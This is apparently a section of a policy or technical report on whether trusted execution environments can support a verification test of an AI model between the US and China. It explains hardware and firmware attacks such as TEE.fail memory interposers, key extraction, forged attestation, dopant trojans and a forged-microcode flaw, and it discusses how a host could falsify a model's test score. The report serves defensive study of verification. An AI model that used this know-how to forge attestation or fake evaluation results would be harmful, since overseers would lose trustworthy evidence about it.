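The witnesses still need to know that the key they record is inside a real chip. *Genie* (2018), a proposal for sharing genetic data, points out that even if Intel published every processor's public key, users would have to trust the certificates that Intel signed for them. A ceremony replaces some of that trust with physical inspection. It would have to take place in a shielded room with no network connection, because the machine could otherwise relay the challenge to a computer elsewhere.

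It also matters which key the parties record. An Nvidia identity key is permanent, but an AMD endorsement key changes with the firmware, so the parties would have to repeat the ceremony after each update. On an Intel machine, recording the PCK would leave them exposed to misuse of Intel's stored copy of the processor's secret. They could instead record the attestation key that the quoting enclave generated for itself. To keep that key through a restart, the enclave would have to save it encrypted with the machine's seal key, so the parties would have to trust Intel's claim that it has erased the root seal key.

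Some current products give the owner a role, but they all still rely on the maker's certification. In AMD's older SEV scheme, a cloud company can certify a platform key alongside AMD's own certificate. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes another type of key, for which cloud companies request certificates that AMD signs with its own keys. Intel's Flexible Launch Control lets the owner decide which enclaves can start on a machine, but the machine's certificate still comes from Intel.

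Letting the owner install the chip's secret would also create a new problem, since the owner in the worked case is the US company. It could keep a copy and forge the reports itself. A fairer version would have each state enter a random number that the other can't see, with the chip combining the two into its secret:

secret = random number from state A ⊕ random number from state B

Here ⊕ combines the numbers bit by bit. Neither state could calculate the result from its own number alone. This scheme would need a new chip, and both states would have to trust the chip to combine the numbers correctly and keep no record for its maker.

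A treaty certificate authority would be a joint office that certifies the machines both states accept. Software could do much of this work. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) notes that users can verify SGX reports through a dedicated public key infrastructure as well as through Intel's service. The office could sign a list of recorded chip keys and approved firmware, and the checking program would reject anything not on the list. But if the office certified any key with a valid Intel certificate, it would certify the agency's false key too, so it would also need the ceremony.

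Giving the office Intel's registration role would be more ambitious. According to Intel's documentation, each machine belongs to one registration authority and must generate new platform keys to move to another. The new authority would need Intel's database of genuine processors, and the processors would have to encrypt their platform keys for it. The office would then receive the material from which Intel calculates the PCK, so the power to forge reports would move to the office. Adding an extra signature to the maker's seems safer.

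Threshold signing addresses the question of who inside such an office holds its key. The parties divide a signing key into n shares so that any k of them can sign together and any smaller group can't. In the standard way of dividing a secret s, somebody picks random coefficients a₁ to aₖ₋₁ and forms

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

where p is a large prime. Party i receives the value f(i). Any k values determine the curve and hence s, while k − 1 values leave every possible s equally likely. For signing, the parties can generate the shares jointly, so that nobody ever knows s, and then use them to produce a signature without putting the key together. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so the checking program needs no changes.

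When any k of n key holders can sign a certificate, forging one takes k dishonest holders and blocking an honest one takes n − k + 1. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so making forgery harder makes blocking easier. If the United States, China and a third country each hold a share and any two can sign, no single state can block a certificate, but the United States can forge one by winning over the third country. If the two rivals hold the only shares and both must sign, either can block a certificate but cannot forge one alone.

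The arrangement with two shares looks better for an enclave because a forged certificate can expose the weights or the questions, while a blocked one only prevents a test. Either state can already stop a test by withholding its own secret, so a veto over certificates gives it little extra power.

None of this takes the firmware-signing key away from the maker of an existing chip. Intel or Nvidia could split its current key into shares, but someone at the company has already had access to the whole key and may have kept a copy. A key that the two states generated jointly would work only in new chips built to accept it.

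With existing chips, the states could at least freeze the firmware. They would agree on particular versions, save their measurements and reject every later version, including security fixes. If the vendor were later ordered to sign false firmware, its measurement would not match the saved ones and both sides would reject it, provided the code that takes the measurements reports them accurately. On an Nvidia GPU, the first part of that code is in read-only memory, which a later update can't change. The states would still have to trust whatever Nvidia had put into the chip and the firmware before the freeze.

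## Attacks by the party that hosts the machine

The compelled certificate works only if Intel cooperates. A host can also forge a report by extracting the signing key from its own server. Researchers did this in 2025 with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### Why the host matters more than in a cloud

A TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing the chip and controlling the data, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). In a commercial cloud, Microsoft might run the chip, Intel might secure it and a bank might control the data. Microsoft has little reason to spy on the bank, and a scandal would cost it far more than the bank's data is worth.

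In the worked case, the US company runs the machine, owns the model under test, and wants that model to score low. The US government may want China's test questions, and could send specialists to work on the server in a laboratory for months before the test, with nobody from China present. If the machine were in Beijing, the Chinese state would have the same opportunity.

An attestation report authenticates the platform but gives no details of its surroundings, so users have to trust the place where the machine is kept (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*).

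### How TEE.fail works

Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik announced TEE.fail in October 2025, an attack that works on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory modules. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work, which covered Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6.

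The attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and copies the signals passing through. The team built one from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They trace an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a set-up to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019). Companies that rely on TEEs had often cited the expense as a reason not to worry. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a host already has.

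The interposer sees only ciphertext. The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic:

ciphertext = E(K, address, data)

The key K stays the same until the machine restarts, so if the processor writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext, but can learn which value it corresponds to and recognise that value later. This attack works well when only a few values are possible. It would work badly on model weights, because a 16-byte block holds 16 weights at 8 bits each and rarely repeats. But if a short key unlocks the weights, the attacker could target that key instead.

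Chuang and colleagues targeted the PCK, the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys. To sign with the PCK, the processor works through a secret number a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose which entry to read from a small table. The observer has already seen the ciphertext of every entry, so each lookup reveals a few bits of the secret number. That number and the finished signature together determine the signing key, and the team needed to observe only one signing operation.

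Researchers extracted a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the best rating in Intel's scheme, so a missing security update does not explain the result. They used the PCK to certify their own attestation keys, then signed whatever reports they liked on machines with no trusted execution environment (TEE) protection. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, describes this as a three-minute attack. One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and the attacker has to connect it only once.

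The researchers defeated Nvidia's confidential mode without touching an Nvidia chip. An Nvidia attestation report proves that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, but it does not tie that GPU to a particular virtual machine. The researchers, who said they did not own a GPU, presented a report from someone else's GPU alongside their forged Intel report. They then ran a language-model program without protection while its users saw valid attestation for both the Intel and Nvidia chips.

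Chantasantitam and colleagues put the GPU's evidence inside the processor's report, but anyone who holds the Intel key can forge that report. Their adversary model excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs.

The result against AMD was narrower. AMD's recent processors hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the host's software, but the interposer reads it directly from the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. The enclave in the worked case could still be exposed, because it also keeps in memory a private key that decrypts both parties' secrets. The team took this kind of key from an SGX enclave belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain, and used it to obtain the network's master key without forging any attestation report.

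### Other attacks open to a host

TEE.fail is one of a series of attacks. Two others, BadRAM and Battering RAM, exploit aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. This lets the host reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. The cost column includes only the price of the equipment.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Cost | What the researchers obtained |
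|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 servers | Brief physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel's PCK and forged reports; keys from inside an AMD virtual machine; use of another machine's Nvidia report |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on older DDR4 servers | As for TEE.fail | About $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | Physical access, with a device that alters memory signals | About $50 | Power to read and write protected SGX memory |
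| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | Tampering once with a memory module | About $10 | A valid report for an altered virtual machine |
| Voltage and clock glitches | AMD's security processor | Physical access to the circuit board during start-up | Low | Malicious firmware running on the security processor |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | AMD EPYC Milan | Software control of the host and its firmware | No special equipment | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys, for every firmware version |

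The Battering RAM and TEE.fail papers appear in the 2026 proceedings of the IEEE's main security conference. A host may not have to open the case to attack the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), in the last row of the table, describes a software-only attack on Milan, the first AMD server generation with SEV-SNP.

AMD hashes the root seed behind its attestation keys in one direction, from newer firmware versions to older ones, so that someone who breaks old firmware can't work out the keys for its replacement. Shen and Qin exploited a flaw that AMD had briefly disclosed in 2021, which let them run their own code on the security processor under old firmware. They found that AMD had protected the chip's fuses against reading but not properly against writing, and used this to recover the root seed. The seed let them calculate the key for any version and sign reports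 that listed the firmware as fully updated.

AMD learned of the attack's two stages in January and April 2026. The parties can avoid this particular attack by not using Milan chips. Both researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. Their paper is ordinary, responsible security research, but American negotiators would presumably notice that it shows Chinese specialists can extract the attestation secret from an American server chip.

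A host can also learn a good deal without breaking encryption. A virtual machine protected by TDX still shares physical hardware with the host, as Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) explain in their paper on the TDXRay attack. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, TDXRay reconstructs the prompts users send to a language model inside an encrypted virtual machine. In the worked case, those prompts would be the 500 secret questions.

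### A forged report in the worked case

Suppose the US company, or an agency with access to its building, has extracted the PCK from the test machine and removed the interposer. On the day of the test, it can forge a report as it could with a compelled certificate, but signs it with the stolen key. Every certificate in the chain is real, and the Chinese institute's checks all pass.

Witnessed registration protects the institute against a compelled certificate but not against this theft, because the witnesses recorded the key that was stolen. Recording the attestation key instead would stop a thief who has only the PCK. But the same machine uses the attestation key to sign reports, and Intel acknowledges that interposers can be used against SGX attestation keys.

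The company then receives the questions and can sign any score. If the model's true score were 212, the company could report 40 with the correct hash of the weights it deploys, and nothing in the signed result would look wrong.

If the institute hosts the machine in China and uses a forged report to persuade the company to release the key to its weights, it can decrypt the whole model. It can then run the model for as long as it likes, fine-tune it, or hand it to Chinese developers. It can also sign a score of 480 and accuse the company of building a dangerous model.

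The US company has more to lose from a leak, because the Chinese institute can write new questions but leaked weights cannot be recovered. The company would therefore have a strong reason to insist on putting the machine in an American building, where the institute can least trust the score.

### The makers' position

The makers do not dispute that the attacks work, but say they never claimed TEEs would stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and maintained its position after TEE.fail. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

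In a 2026 technical paper, Intel claims to protect confidentiality and integrity against software attacks, and to prevent replay, in which an attacker puts back old data. Against physical attackers, it claims only partial confidentiality and no protection from replay. Partial confidentiality means that the encryption holds if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, as a thief who steals the memory modules would, but not if the attacker watches it change.

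These limits are reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own buildings, but companies are less careful in their marketing. Goodin found that Nvidia claimed elsewhere that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and he counted more than a dozen other organisations that made similarly confusing or false claims. Two governments should rely on the technical documents, in which the makers exclude the adversary that matters most to a verification agreement.

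Existing machines will stay vulnerable because the memory encryption engine is part of the processor's circuitry. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption with microcode, the low-level code that it can update after selling a processor.

### Lists of known chips

Customers of TEE services have responded to these attacks mostly by checking whose machine they are dealing with. The simplest way is to keep a list of acceptable processors, identified by each chip's unique number, and reject reports from all others. After WireTap, Secret Network similarly restricted itself to an approved list of machines and suspended the addition of new ones.

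A list of accepted chips limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the maker's certificate ties each key to the number of the chip it came from. A thief with chip A's key can forge any number of reports, but they will all name chip A. If chip A is in an unrelated server and isn't on the list, the reports are useless.

Several schemes turn the list into signed certificates:

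- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are statements that a given machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, allow somebody other than the owner to sign, so a joint treaty office could do it. The default lifetime is five years, which is much too long for this purpose.
- AMD's loaded endorsement keys show that a report came from a particular cloud company's machine.
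- TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own design, lets any organisation sign the chip numbers of its Intel, AMD or Arm machines. Checking a signature adds about 5 milliseconds.

All of these methods establish who has the machine, but the customer must then trust that party's guards. Sakurai acknowledges this and excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. In the worked case, the organisation itself is the attacker. The Chinese institute would put the US company's server on its list, and the company would forge reports from that server. Lists don't restrain the host, but they are still worth having because they stop outsiders from posing as the test machine.

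### Proof of location

A related idea is to prove which building a machine is in. Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which ties the TEE's report to a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip that stores keys and records what a computer booted. The data-centre operator certifies the module. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes this as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the operator. For rival states, the operator's root is the problem because the operator is the host. The module also has its own weaknesses, and Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an attack that needs no physical access.

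The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what two rivals would need. Its members, who don't trust each other, jointly run a register of chips and their locations. According to Sakurai, the evidence for an entry can include tamper-evident radio tags and a visit by members to see the machine, and each addition needs a majority vote. Two states could run a similar register and require both to approve each entry. But a visit only proves where the machine was that day, and the host could carry out the TEE.fail attack, which takes three minutes, after the visitors leave.

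### Stronger memory encryption

Changing the encryption would deal with the cause. If the processor mixed a counter into every write, the same data would give a different ciphertext each time:

ciphertext = E(K, address, counter, data)

Intel's first SGX chips, made for personal computers, varied the encryption on every write. They protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, whereas server chips have to protect up to a terabyte. The counters used to vary the encryption take up space and time. Intel told Goodin that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in cost. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

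Intel's newer server chips have an optional integrity mode that stores a short authentication code with each 64 bytes of memory. This mode makes aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM harder, but it doesn't stop an interposer that only observes memory traffic, and according to Intel it doesn't stop replay attacks.

*SecDDR* (2022), a research design, has each memory module prove its identity to the processor and agree on a new key each time the machine starts. This protects mainly against altered or replayed data. It also adds a certificate authority for the modules, possibly their manufacturer, so the two states would have to trust one more company.

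Software can imitate the counter. TEE.fail suggests storing a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of sensitive data, which doubles the space but makes repeats unlikely. The parties could accept the extra space for the enclave's private key, and they write that code themselves. They can't do the same for Intel's attestation programs, which Intel would have to rewrite and re-sign. A new chip would be a better long-term solution, but chipmakers have little commercial reason to build one for a handful of treaty machines.

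### Guards from both sides

The remaining defense is to keep the host away from the machine. If physical attacks need physical access, the two states can put the machine in a room that neither can enter alone, with each state supplying its own guards, locks and cameras. The room's requirements follow fairly directly from the attacks it has to prevent.

Guarding has to start before the server first runs. A host left alone with the server for an afternoon may already have its key, and inspectors who arrive later will find a machine that looks normal. The two states would therefore have to take joint custody of a sealed server that neither has used, or have the server discard its old keys and generate new ones in front of both. Sakurai mentions a factory reset for SGX that can do this. On an Intel server with several processors, the new platform keys would then go through Intel's registration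 service again.

The inspectors also have to check the memory. An interposer like the one in TEE.fail is an extra board in the memory slot and should be easy to see. BadRAM altered the data that a memory module reports about itself, which a visual inspection would not reveal. The safest approach is probably for both sides to buy the modules together, keep them in joint custody and compare some of them with samples in a laboratory.

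Guards must watch the machine continuously during the test. If an attack takes three minutes, a camera that works 99.9% of the time still leaves about ten minutes unwatched in a week, enough for three attacks. Each side would want its own cameras and storage, with the cameras pointed at a closed case instead of at screens or cables that might reveal secrets. Since either side's guards could carry in a device, both sides would have to submit to searches, and nobody could be left alone with the machine.

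A guarded room doesn't stop attacks through software. If the company's administrators can log in from outside, they could try an attack like TDXRay or reload old firmware. The machine should have no network connection and no remote management, and both sides should watch as somebody loads the agreed software and firmware. The encrypted weights and questions can arrive on storage drives.

The attestation key remains in the processor after the test. Someone who later extracts it can't recover the questions or weights, provided the enclave erased its own private key. But they could forge a second report with the original random number and a different score, and claim it was the genuine one. Both parties should therefore have signed copies of the report and result before the guards leave. They could then destroy the processor, since losing it is a smaller problem than a dispute over which score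 is genuine.

All this is feasible for a few tests a year in a dedicated building. It would be hard in a commercial data centre, where technicians replace parts every day and the company would not want Chinese officials near its other servers. Goodin also raises the possibility of a government ordering a cloud company to attack a machine in its own network. Unlike a certificate of ownership or a reputation for good security, joint guards would make such an order difficult to carry out in secret.

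Two states that can guard a computer this well should still use a TEE. The guards provide much of the protection that attestation was supposed to provide, even if the agreed software runs on an ordinary machine in a locked room. But the TEE makes cheating harder if a guard takes a bribe or a camera fails, because the cheat must then bring an interposer and know how to use it, instead of copying an unencrypted drive. It slows the computer only slightly and doesn't weaken secrecy. The parties should release their secrets only if they trust the guards as well as the TEE, and neither guards nor cameras can reveal a flaw that the maker put inside the chip.

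## What a chip's maker could hide

A maker can betray an enclave by building a trojan into the silicon, by signing malicious firmware, or by keeping quiet about a flaw it knows of. The trojan requires the most foresight, because the maker has to put it in the chip before it leaves the factory, probably years before anyone agrees on a test. The maker can wait to sign malicious firmware until the two states have chosen a date and a machine. Keeping quiet requires no preparation, and an investigator who later finds the flaw might see only an ordinary bug.

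### Trojans without extra circuitry

The obvious way to build a trojan is to add circuitry, such as a few hundred gates that copy a key when a certain signal arrives. Extra gates take up space, so an inspector with a microscope and the design can look for them. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that an attacker can build a trojan without adding gates.

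A chip's maker could sabotage it by changing the dopants, small amounts of other elements that the factory implants in silicon to control how it conducts. Ordinary logic pairs two types of transistor with opposite dopants. In an inverter, the gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, one transistor connects the output to the power supply and the other connects it to ground. Swapping the dopant in parts of these transistors can make the first conduct permanently and the second never, so the gate always outputs 1. The transistors' shape and the wiring don't change. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* quotes a paper on this method as saying that the circuit "appears legitimate on all wiring layers". It therefore resists close optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good.

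Becker and colleagues tried this on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator makes each 128-bit number by encrypting an internal value c under an internal key K:

output = E(K, c)

The trojan fixes K and most of c at values the attacker knows, leaving only n unpredictable bits. The encryption still scrambles the result, so it passes statistical tests for randomness. With n = 32, the attacker has to try about 4.3 billion possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸.

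In the worked case, the enclave uses random numbers to create the private key that protects both parties' secrets. If it derived that key from a single output of a generator with this trojan, a host who knew about the trojan could try every candidate until one matched the public key in the attestation report. A good server could probably finish in a day. The host would not need to forge the report or access the enclave's memory.

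Nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice when Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues published an extended version of their paper in 2014. This is only slightly reassuring, because a dopant trojan would pass the inspections that most buyers can afford.

### Comparing a chip with its design

The best public test of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, a German and Belgian team that included Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. The team compared four real chips with their design files, one from each of four manufacturing generations. The industry labels these generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. One group planted ten changes per chip at random places, and another searched for them without knowing where they were.

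Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the team couldn't alter finished chips, so it planted changes in the design files afterwards to create mismatches between the designs and the chips. Some edits made a chip appear to have a working logic cell where the design showed only filler, and others swapped one type of cell for another.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Planted changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
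|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

All three missed changes were exchanged cells on the newest chip. At that size, dust or a single hair could hide a whole row of cells. The team expected better results from a clean room and a specialised microscope.

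The inspectors needed the complete layout and a chip they could destroy. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back until the lowest layer was visible, then photographed it with a scanning electron microscope. Doing the same to a confidential GPU would take far more work. The inspectors examined 0.962 square millimetres of the 28 nm chip, while Nvidia lists the H100 at 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years, and the H100's much smaller features would require sharper images. A government could buy more microscopes, so time alone doesn't rule this out. But the inspection destroys the chip, which can then never run the test, and whether a few destroyed samples are good evidence about the remaining chips is a separate problem.

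But a better microscope may not be enough. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images using an improved method that compares the positions of the vertical metal connections in each cell. The method caught every planted change, including the three the first team had missed. But they also found seven pairs of cells that have different functions and identical patterns of connections, five of them on the 28 nm chip. Several pairs have exactly opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

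An attacker who chooses cells deliberately can exploit these pairs. Dorschel and colleagues laid out a small open-source processor in the 28 nm technology and exchanged two cells without moving a wire. The processor then treated every program as if it had the highest privileges, so any program could read secret keys. They did not manufacture the altered design. The backdoor was also crude, because the first program to try something forbidden would succeed and might give it away. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more exchanges. Designers who want an inspectable chip can avoid the look-alike cells, which would make the chip only slightly larger or slower.

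Both studies assume that the designer is honest and that someone else tampers with the design on its way to the factory or once it is there. That is a sensible fear for Nvidia, which designs its chips and pays Taiwan's TSMC to make them, but the Chinese institute has to worry about Nvidia itself. If Nvidia put the backdoor in the design, the finished chip would match the design and the comparison would find nothing. The institute would have to understand what billions of transistors do, as well as check that they are in the right place. It would also need the design file, one of Nvidia's most valuable secrets.

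### Malicious firmware in an ordinary release

Firmware is easier to hide something in, and the maker can change it after the sale. Freezing the firmware would keep out a special build for the test machine, but a compelled maker could instead put malicious code into the ordinary release that every customer installs. The code would do nothing unless the processor had a certain serial number or the host sent a certain signal. The release would have the same measurement on every machine, and the two states might freeze a version that contained the code.

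Only someone who reads the firmware could find such code. AMD published part of the source code for its security processor in 2023, and Shen and Qin report that an outside researcher then found several flaws in it, including typing errors. This is a reason to insist on source code, provided the parties can compile it and get the same file that the maker signed. They can't begin this check for Nvidia's GPU firmware.

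### Flaws that could pass for accidents

In September 2024, Google's security team told AMD that the team had found a way to forge microcode updates for AMD's processors. Google's advisory, reposted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), covers every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 4. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside the protected virtual machine. The US company has those rights in the worked case.

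AMD signs its microcode, and the processor checks the signature against a short fingerprint of the update. To calculate the fingerprint, AMD used a function called CMAC, which processes the update in blocks under a secret key K:

state(new) = E(K, state(old) ⊕ block)

This works as a fingerprint only while K is secret. Anyone who knows K can reach any state S they like by choosing

block = D(K, S) ⊕ state(old)

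where D is decryption. An attacker can therefore write a malicious update, add one correcting block and end with the fingerprint of an update that AMD really signed. Every processor needs K to check updates, so extracting it from one chip breaks all the chips that share it. Google didn't find this difficult. According to the explanation that Solar Designer quoted a month later, K was an example key from a public NIST document, and AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4.

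As a harmless demonstration, Google made the processor's random number instruction always return 4 and set a flag so that software would ignore the result. A malicious update could leave out the flag and so do in software roughly what Becker and colleagues did with dopants. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* reports that a related flaw affects Zen 5 and that the complete fix requires new BIOS firmware from computer manufacturers.

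Carelessness is the most likely explanation for a published example key in a security product, and nobody has produced evidence of anything worse. But the key would have served well as a backdoor if an agency had asked AMD for one in 2017, when the first Zen chips came out. It worked on every machine for about seven years, and AMD could plausibly call it a mistake when somebody found it.

The flaw also shows how secrecy gives an advantage to those who know of a weakness. AMD sent its customers a fix under embargo on 17 December 2024, and Google published its warning on 3 February 2025, 131 days after it first reported the flaw. During that time, anyone who knew of the flaw could have attacked any unpatched machine. More people were evidently learning of it, because the computer maker ASUS listed the fix on a download page in January and removed the mention within a day or two. Google says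 that customers can now confirm the fix in an attestation report, but that only helps customers who know to check for it.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes a more intricate flaw in the same company's chips. An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an interconnect, and its memory protection depends on a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. AMD's security processor writes this table at start-up. The motherboard firmware, which the host controls, sets where the interconnect sends traffic for devices such as network cards. If an address matches both a memory route and a device route, the device route takes precedence. The researchers set a device route that overlapped the table's location. This diverted the security processor's entries, so the table kept its initial zeros and the machine kept running as if its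 protection were working.

The host could then, without physical access, read and change the protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* gives the attack's success rate as 100%. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and the attack became public in April 2026. A second attack through the interconnect, *Breakfast* (2026), forges attestation on Zen 4 and Zen 5 in at most 25 milliseconds.

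A chip can have no known flaws because nobody outside the company has been able to examine it, so the lack of known flaws in Intel's chips doesn't show that they are safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel too, but gave up because its checks on the interconnect are proprietary and undocumented. They chose AMD partly because it publishes more.

Some hidden functions are deliberate features. Shen and Qin found an undocumented one in the permanent start-up code of AMD's Milan processors. If a certain group of fuses contains a fingerprint of a public key, the chip trusts firmware signed with that key instead of AMD's. The feature may have an innocent commercial reason, such as a large customer that wanted its own keys. But for about five years, buyers of a chip sold specifically for confidential computing had no public description of this way to replace its root of trust. After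 the researchers reported that an attacker could write to those fuses, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack first needs another, previously disclosed flaw.

### What the law can compel

The American government has several ways to demand help. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court can approve surveillance of a foreign power and order a carrier, "landlord, custodian, or other specified person" to secretly provide "all information, facilities, or technical assistance necessary to accomplish the electronic surveillance". A Chinese state institute is part of a foreign power, and "other specified person" could plausibly include a chip company.

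Section 702 of the same act doesn't require a separate court order for each target. However, the target must be a foreigner abroad, and the assistance must come from an "electronic communication service provider". Congress widened that term in 2024 to include most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The wider definition fits the operator of a data centre better than the designer of its chips. It was due to expire in April 2026 unless Congress renewed it, so a treaty could not rely on its exact wording.

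The All Writs Act of 1789 is broader and vaguer. It lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The FBI used it in 2016 to obtain the order that Apple resisted. A federal magistrate in Brooklyn refused a similar order against Apple that year, and the FBI withdrew from the first case, which left open whether the Act allows such orders.

None of these laws mentions signing altered firmware or certifying a false key, and the published cases don't settle whether "assistance" includes either. The cases also don't show that any agency has demanded either from Intel, AMD or Nvidia. They do show that some demands would be secret, so the absence of a public case gives the Chinese institute very little evidence that no demand has been made.

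China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is shorter and more sweeping. In translation, Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The law doesn't prove that every Chinese company is an arm of the intelligence services, though people often cite it as proof. It doesn't mention backdoors or encryption keys, or define how much help is enough. But it provides no procedure for asking a court to set a request aside, which an American chipmaker could at least try to do, as Apple did.

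A separate Chinese rule, in force since September 2021, requires companies that supply hardware or software in China to report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rule also restricts sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's supplier. It requires companies to fix flaws promptly, and it does not authorize the intelligence services to exploit what companies report.

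It gives the state a head start. If a Chinese maker had received Google's report on 25 September 2024, the ministry would have known by 27 September, 81 days before AMD's customers received their fix. The United States has no general rule requiring chipmakers to report flaws to the government this quickly. But American agencies look for flaws themselves, and a federal policy called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process lets them withhold some of what they find from the maker.

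Chinese law gives a company less room to refuse state demands than American law does, and it gives the state earlier warning of flaws, which makes a Chinese chip harder for Washington to accept. But American laws give Beijing little reassurance, and Chinese regulators have already summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors.

### Would a maker risk its market?

The usual reply to these concerns is that chipmakers have a commercial reason not to hide backdoors. Nvidia, Intel and AMD sell to banks, hospitals and governments all over the world, and one proven backdoor could drive many of those customers to a competitor. Engineers would also have to design the trojan and keep it secret for years. The company would fight any government order that put its business at risk, and the government might hesitate to damage one of the country's most valuable industries.

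The risk of exposure is a good argument against a backdoor that operates in every chip, because thousands of researchers can buy one and examine it, and each use is another chance of discovery. The argument is much weaker for a backdoor used once, on one machine, to read the Chinese institute's 500 questions. No other customer would see it operate. The institute would see a valid report and a plausible score, and might never learn that anyone had read its questions.

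If, hypothetically, exposure would cost the company $1 trillion and the chance of exposure is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million. A government might well pay that much for a rival's knowledge of biological weapons, particularly since the company's shareholders would bear most of the loss.

Exposure also does a chip maker much damage only if customers think the maker betrayed them. AMD survived the news that a published example key had protected its microcode for years, because customers took it for a mistake. A maker that had merely kept quiet about a flaw could expect the same treatment. The risk of commercial ruin has not always been a deterrent, either. In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, and arranged for many of the machines to be breakable. The full story became public only in 2020.

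The parties can restore some of the deterrent by making it hard to target a particular machine. They could buy 100 ordinary servers through resellers, freeze the firmware, and draw lots for the one they will use. An agency that had tampered with one server would then have a 1% chance of seeing it chosen, and would have to tamper with all 100 to be certain. The parties should also keep the chosen processor in joint custody after the test, because destroying it would destroy any evidence of tampering it contained.

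Choosing a server at random doesn't protect against dormant code in a release that every customer installs, because the host can activate the code on whichever server is chosen. It also doesn't protect against a flaw the maker has kept secret, because all 100 servers have it.

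## How China and Germany responded to foreign Trusted Platform Modules

China and Germany had to decide whether to trust foreign security chips long before Nvidia sold a confidential GPU. In the early 2000s, computer makers began adding a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). American companies led the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that wrote the standard. China kept foreign TPMs off its market for at least ten years and developed its own chip. Germany was willing to use foreign TPMs if the computer's owner stayed in control of them.

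### What a TPM does, and why a state might object

A TPM responds to commands and doesn't read the computer's memory or run its programs. During start-up, it records the software in a running value, which it can sign for attestation, much as an enclave's chip does. It can also seal a key, releasing it only if the running value is the expected one. Windows can seal its disk-encryption key this way, so the disk stays locked if a thief boots a stolen laptop with altered software.

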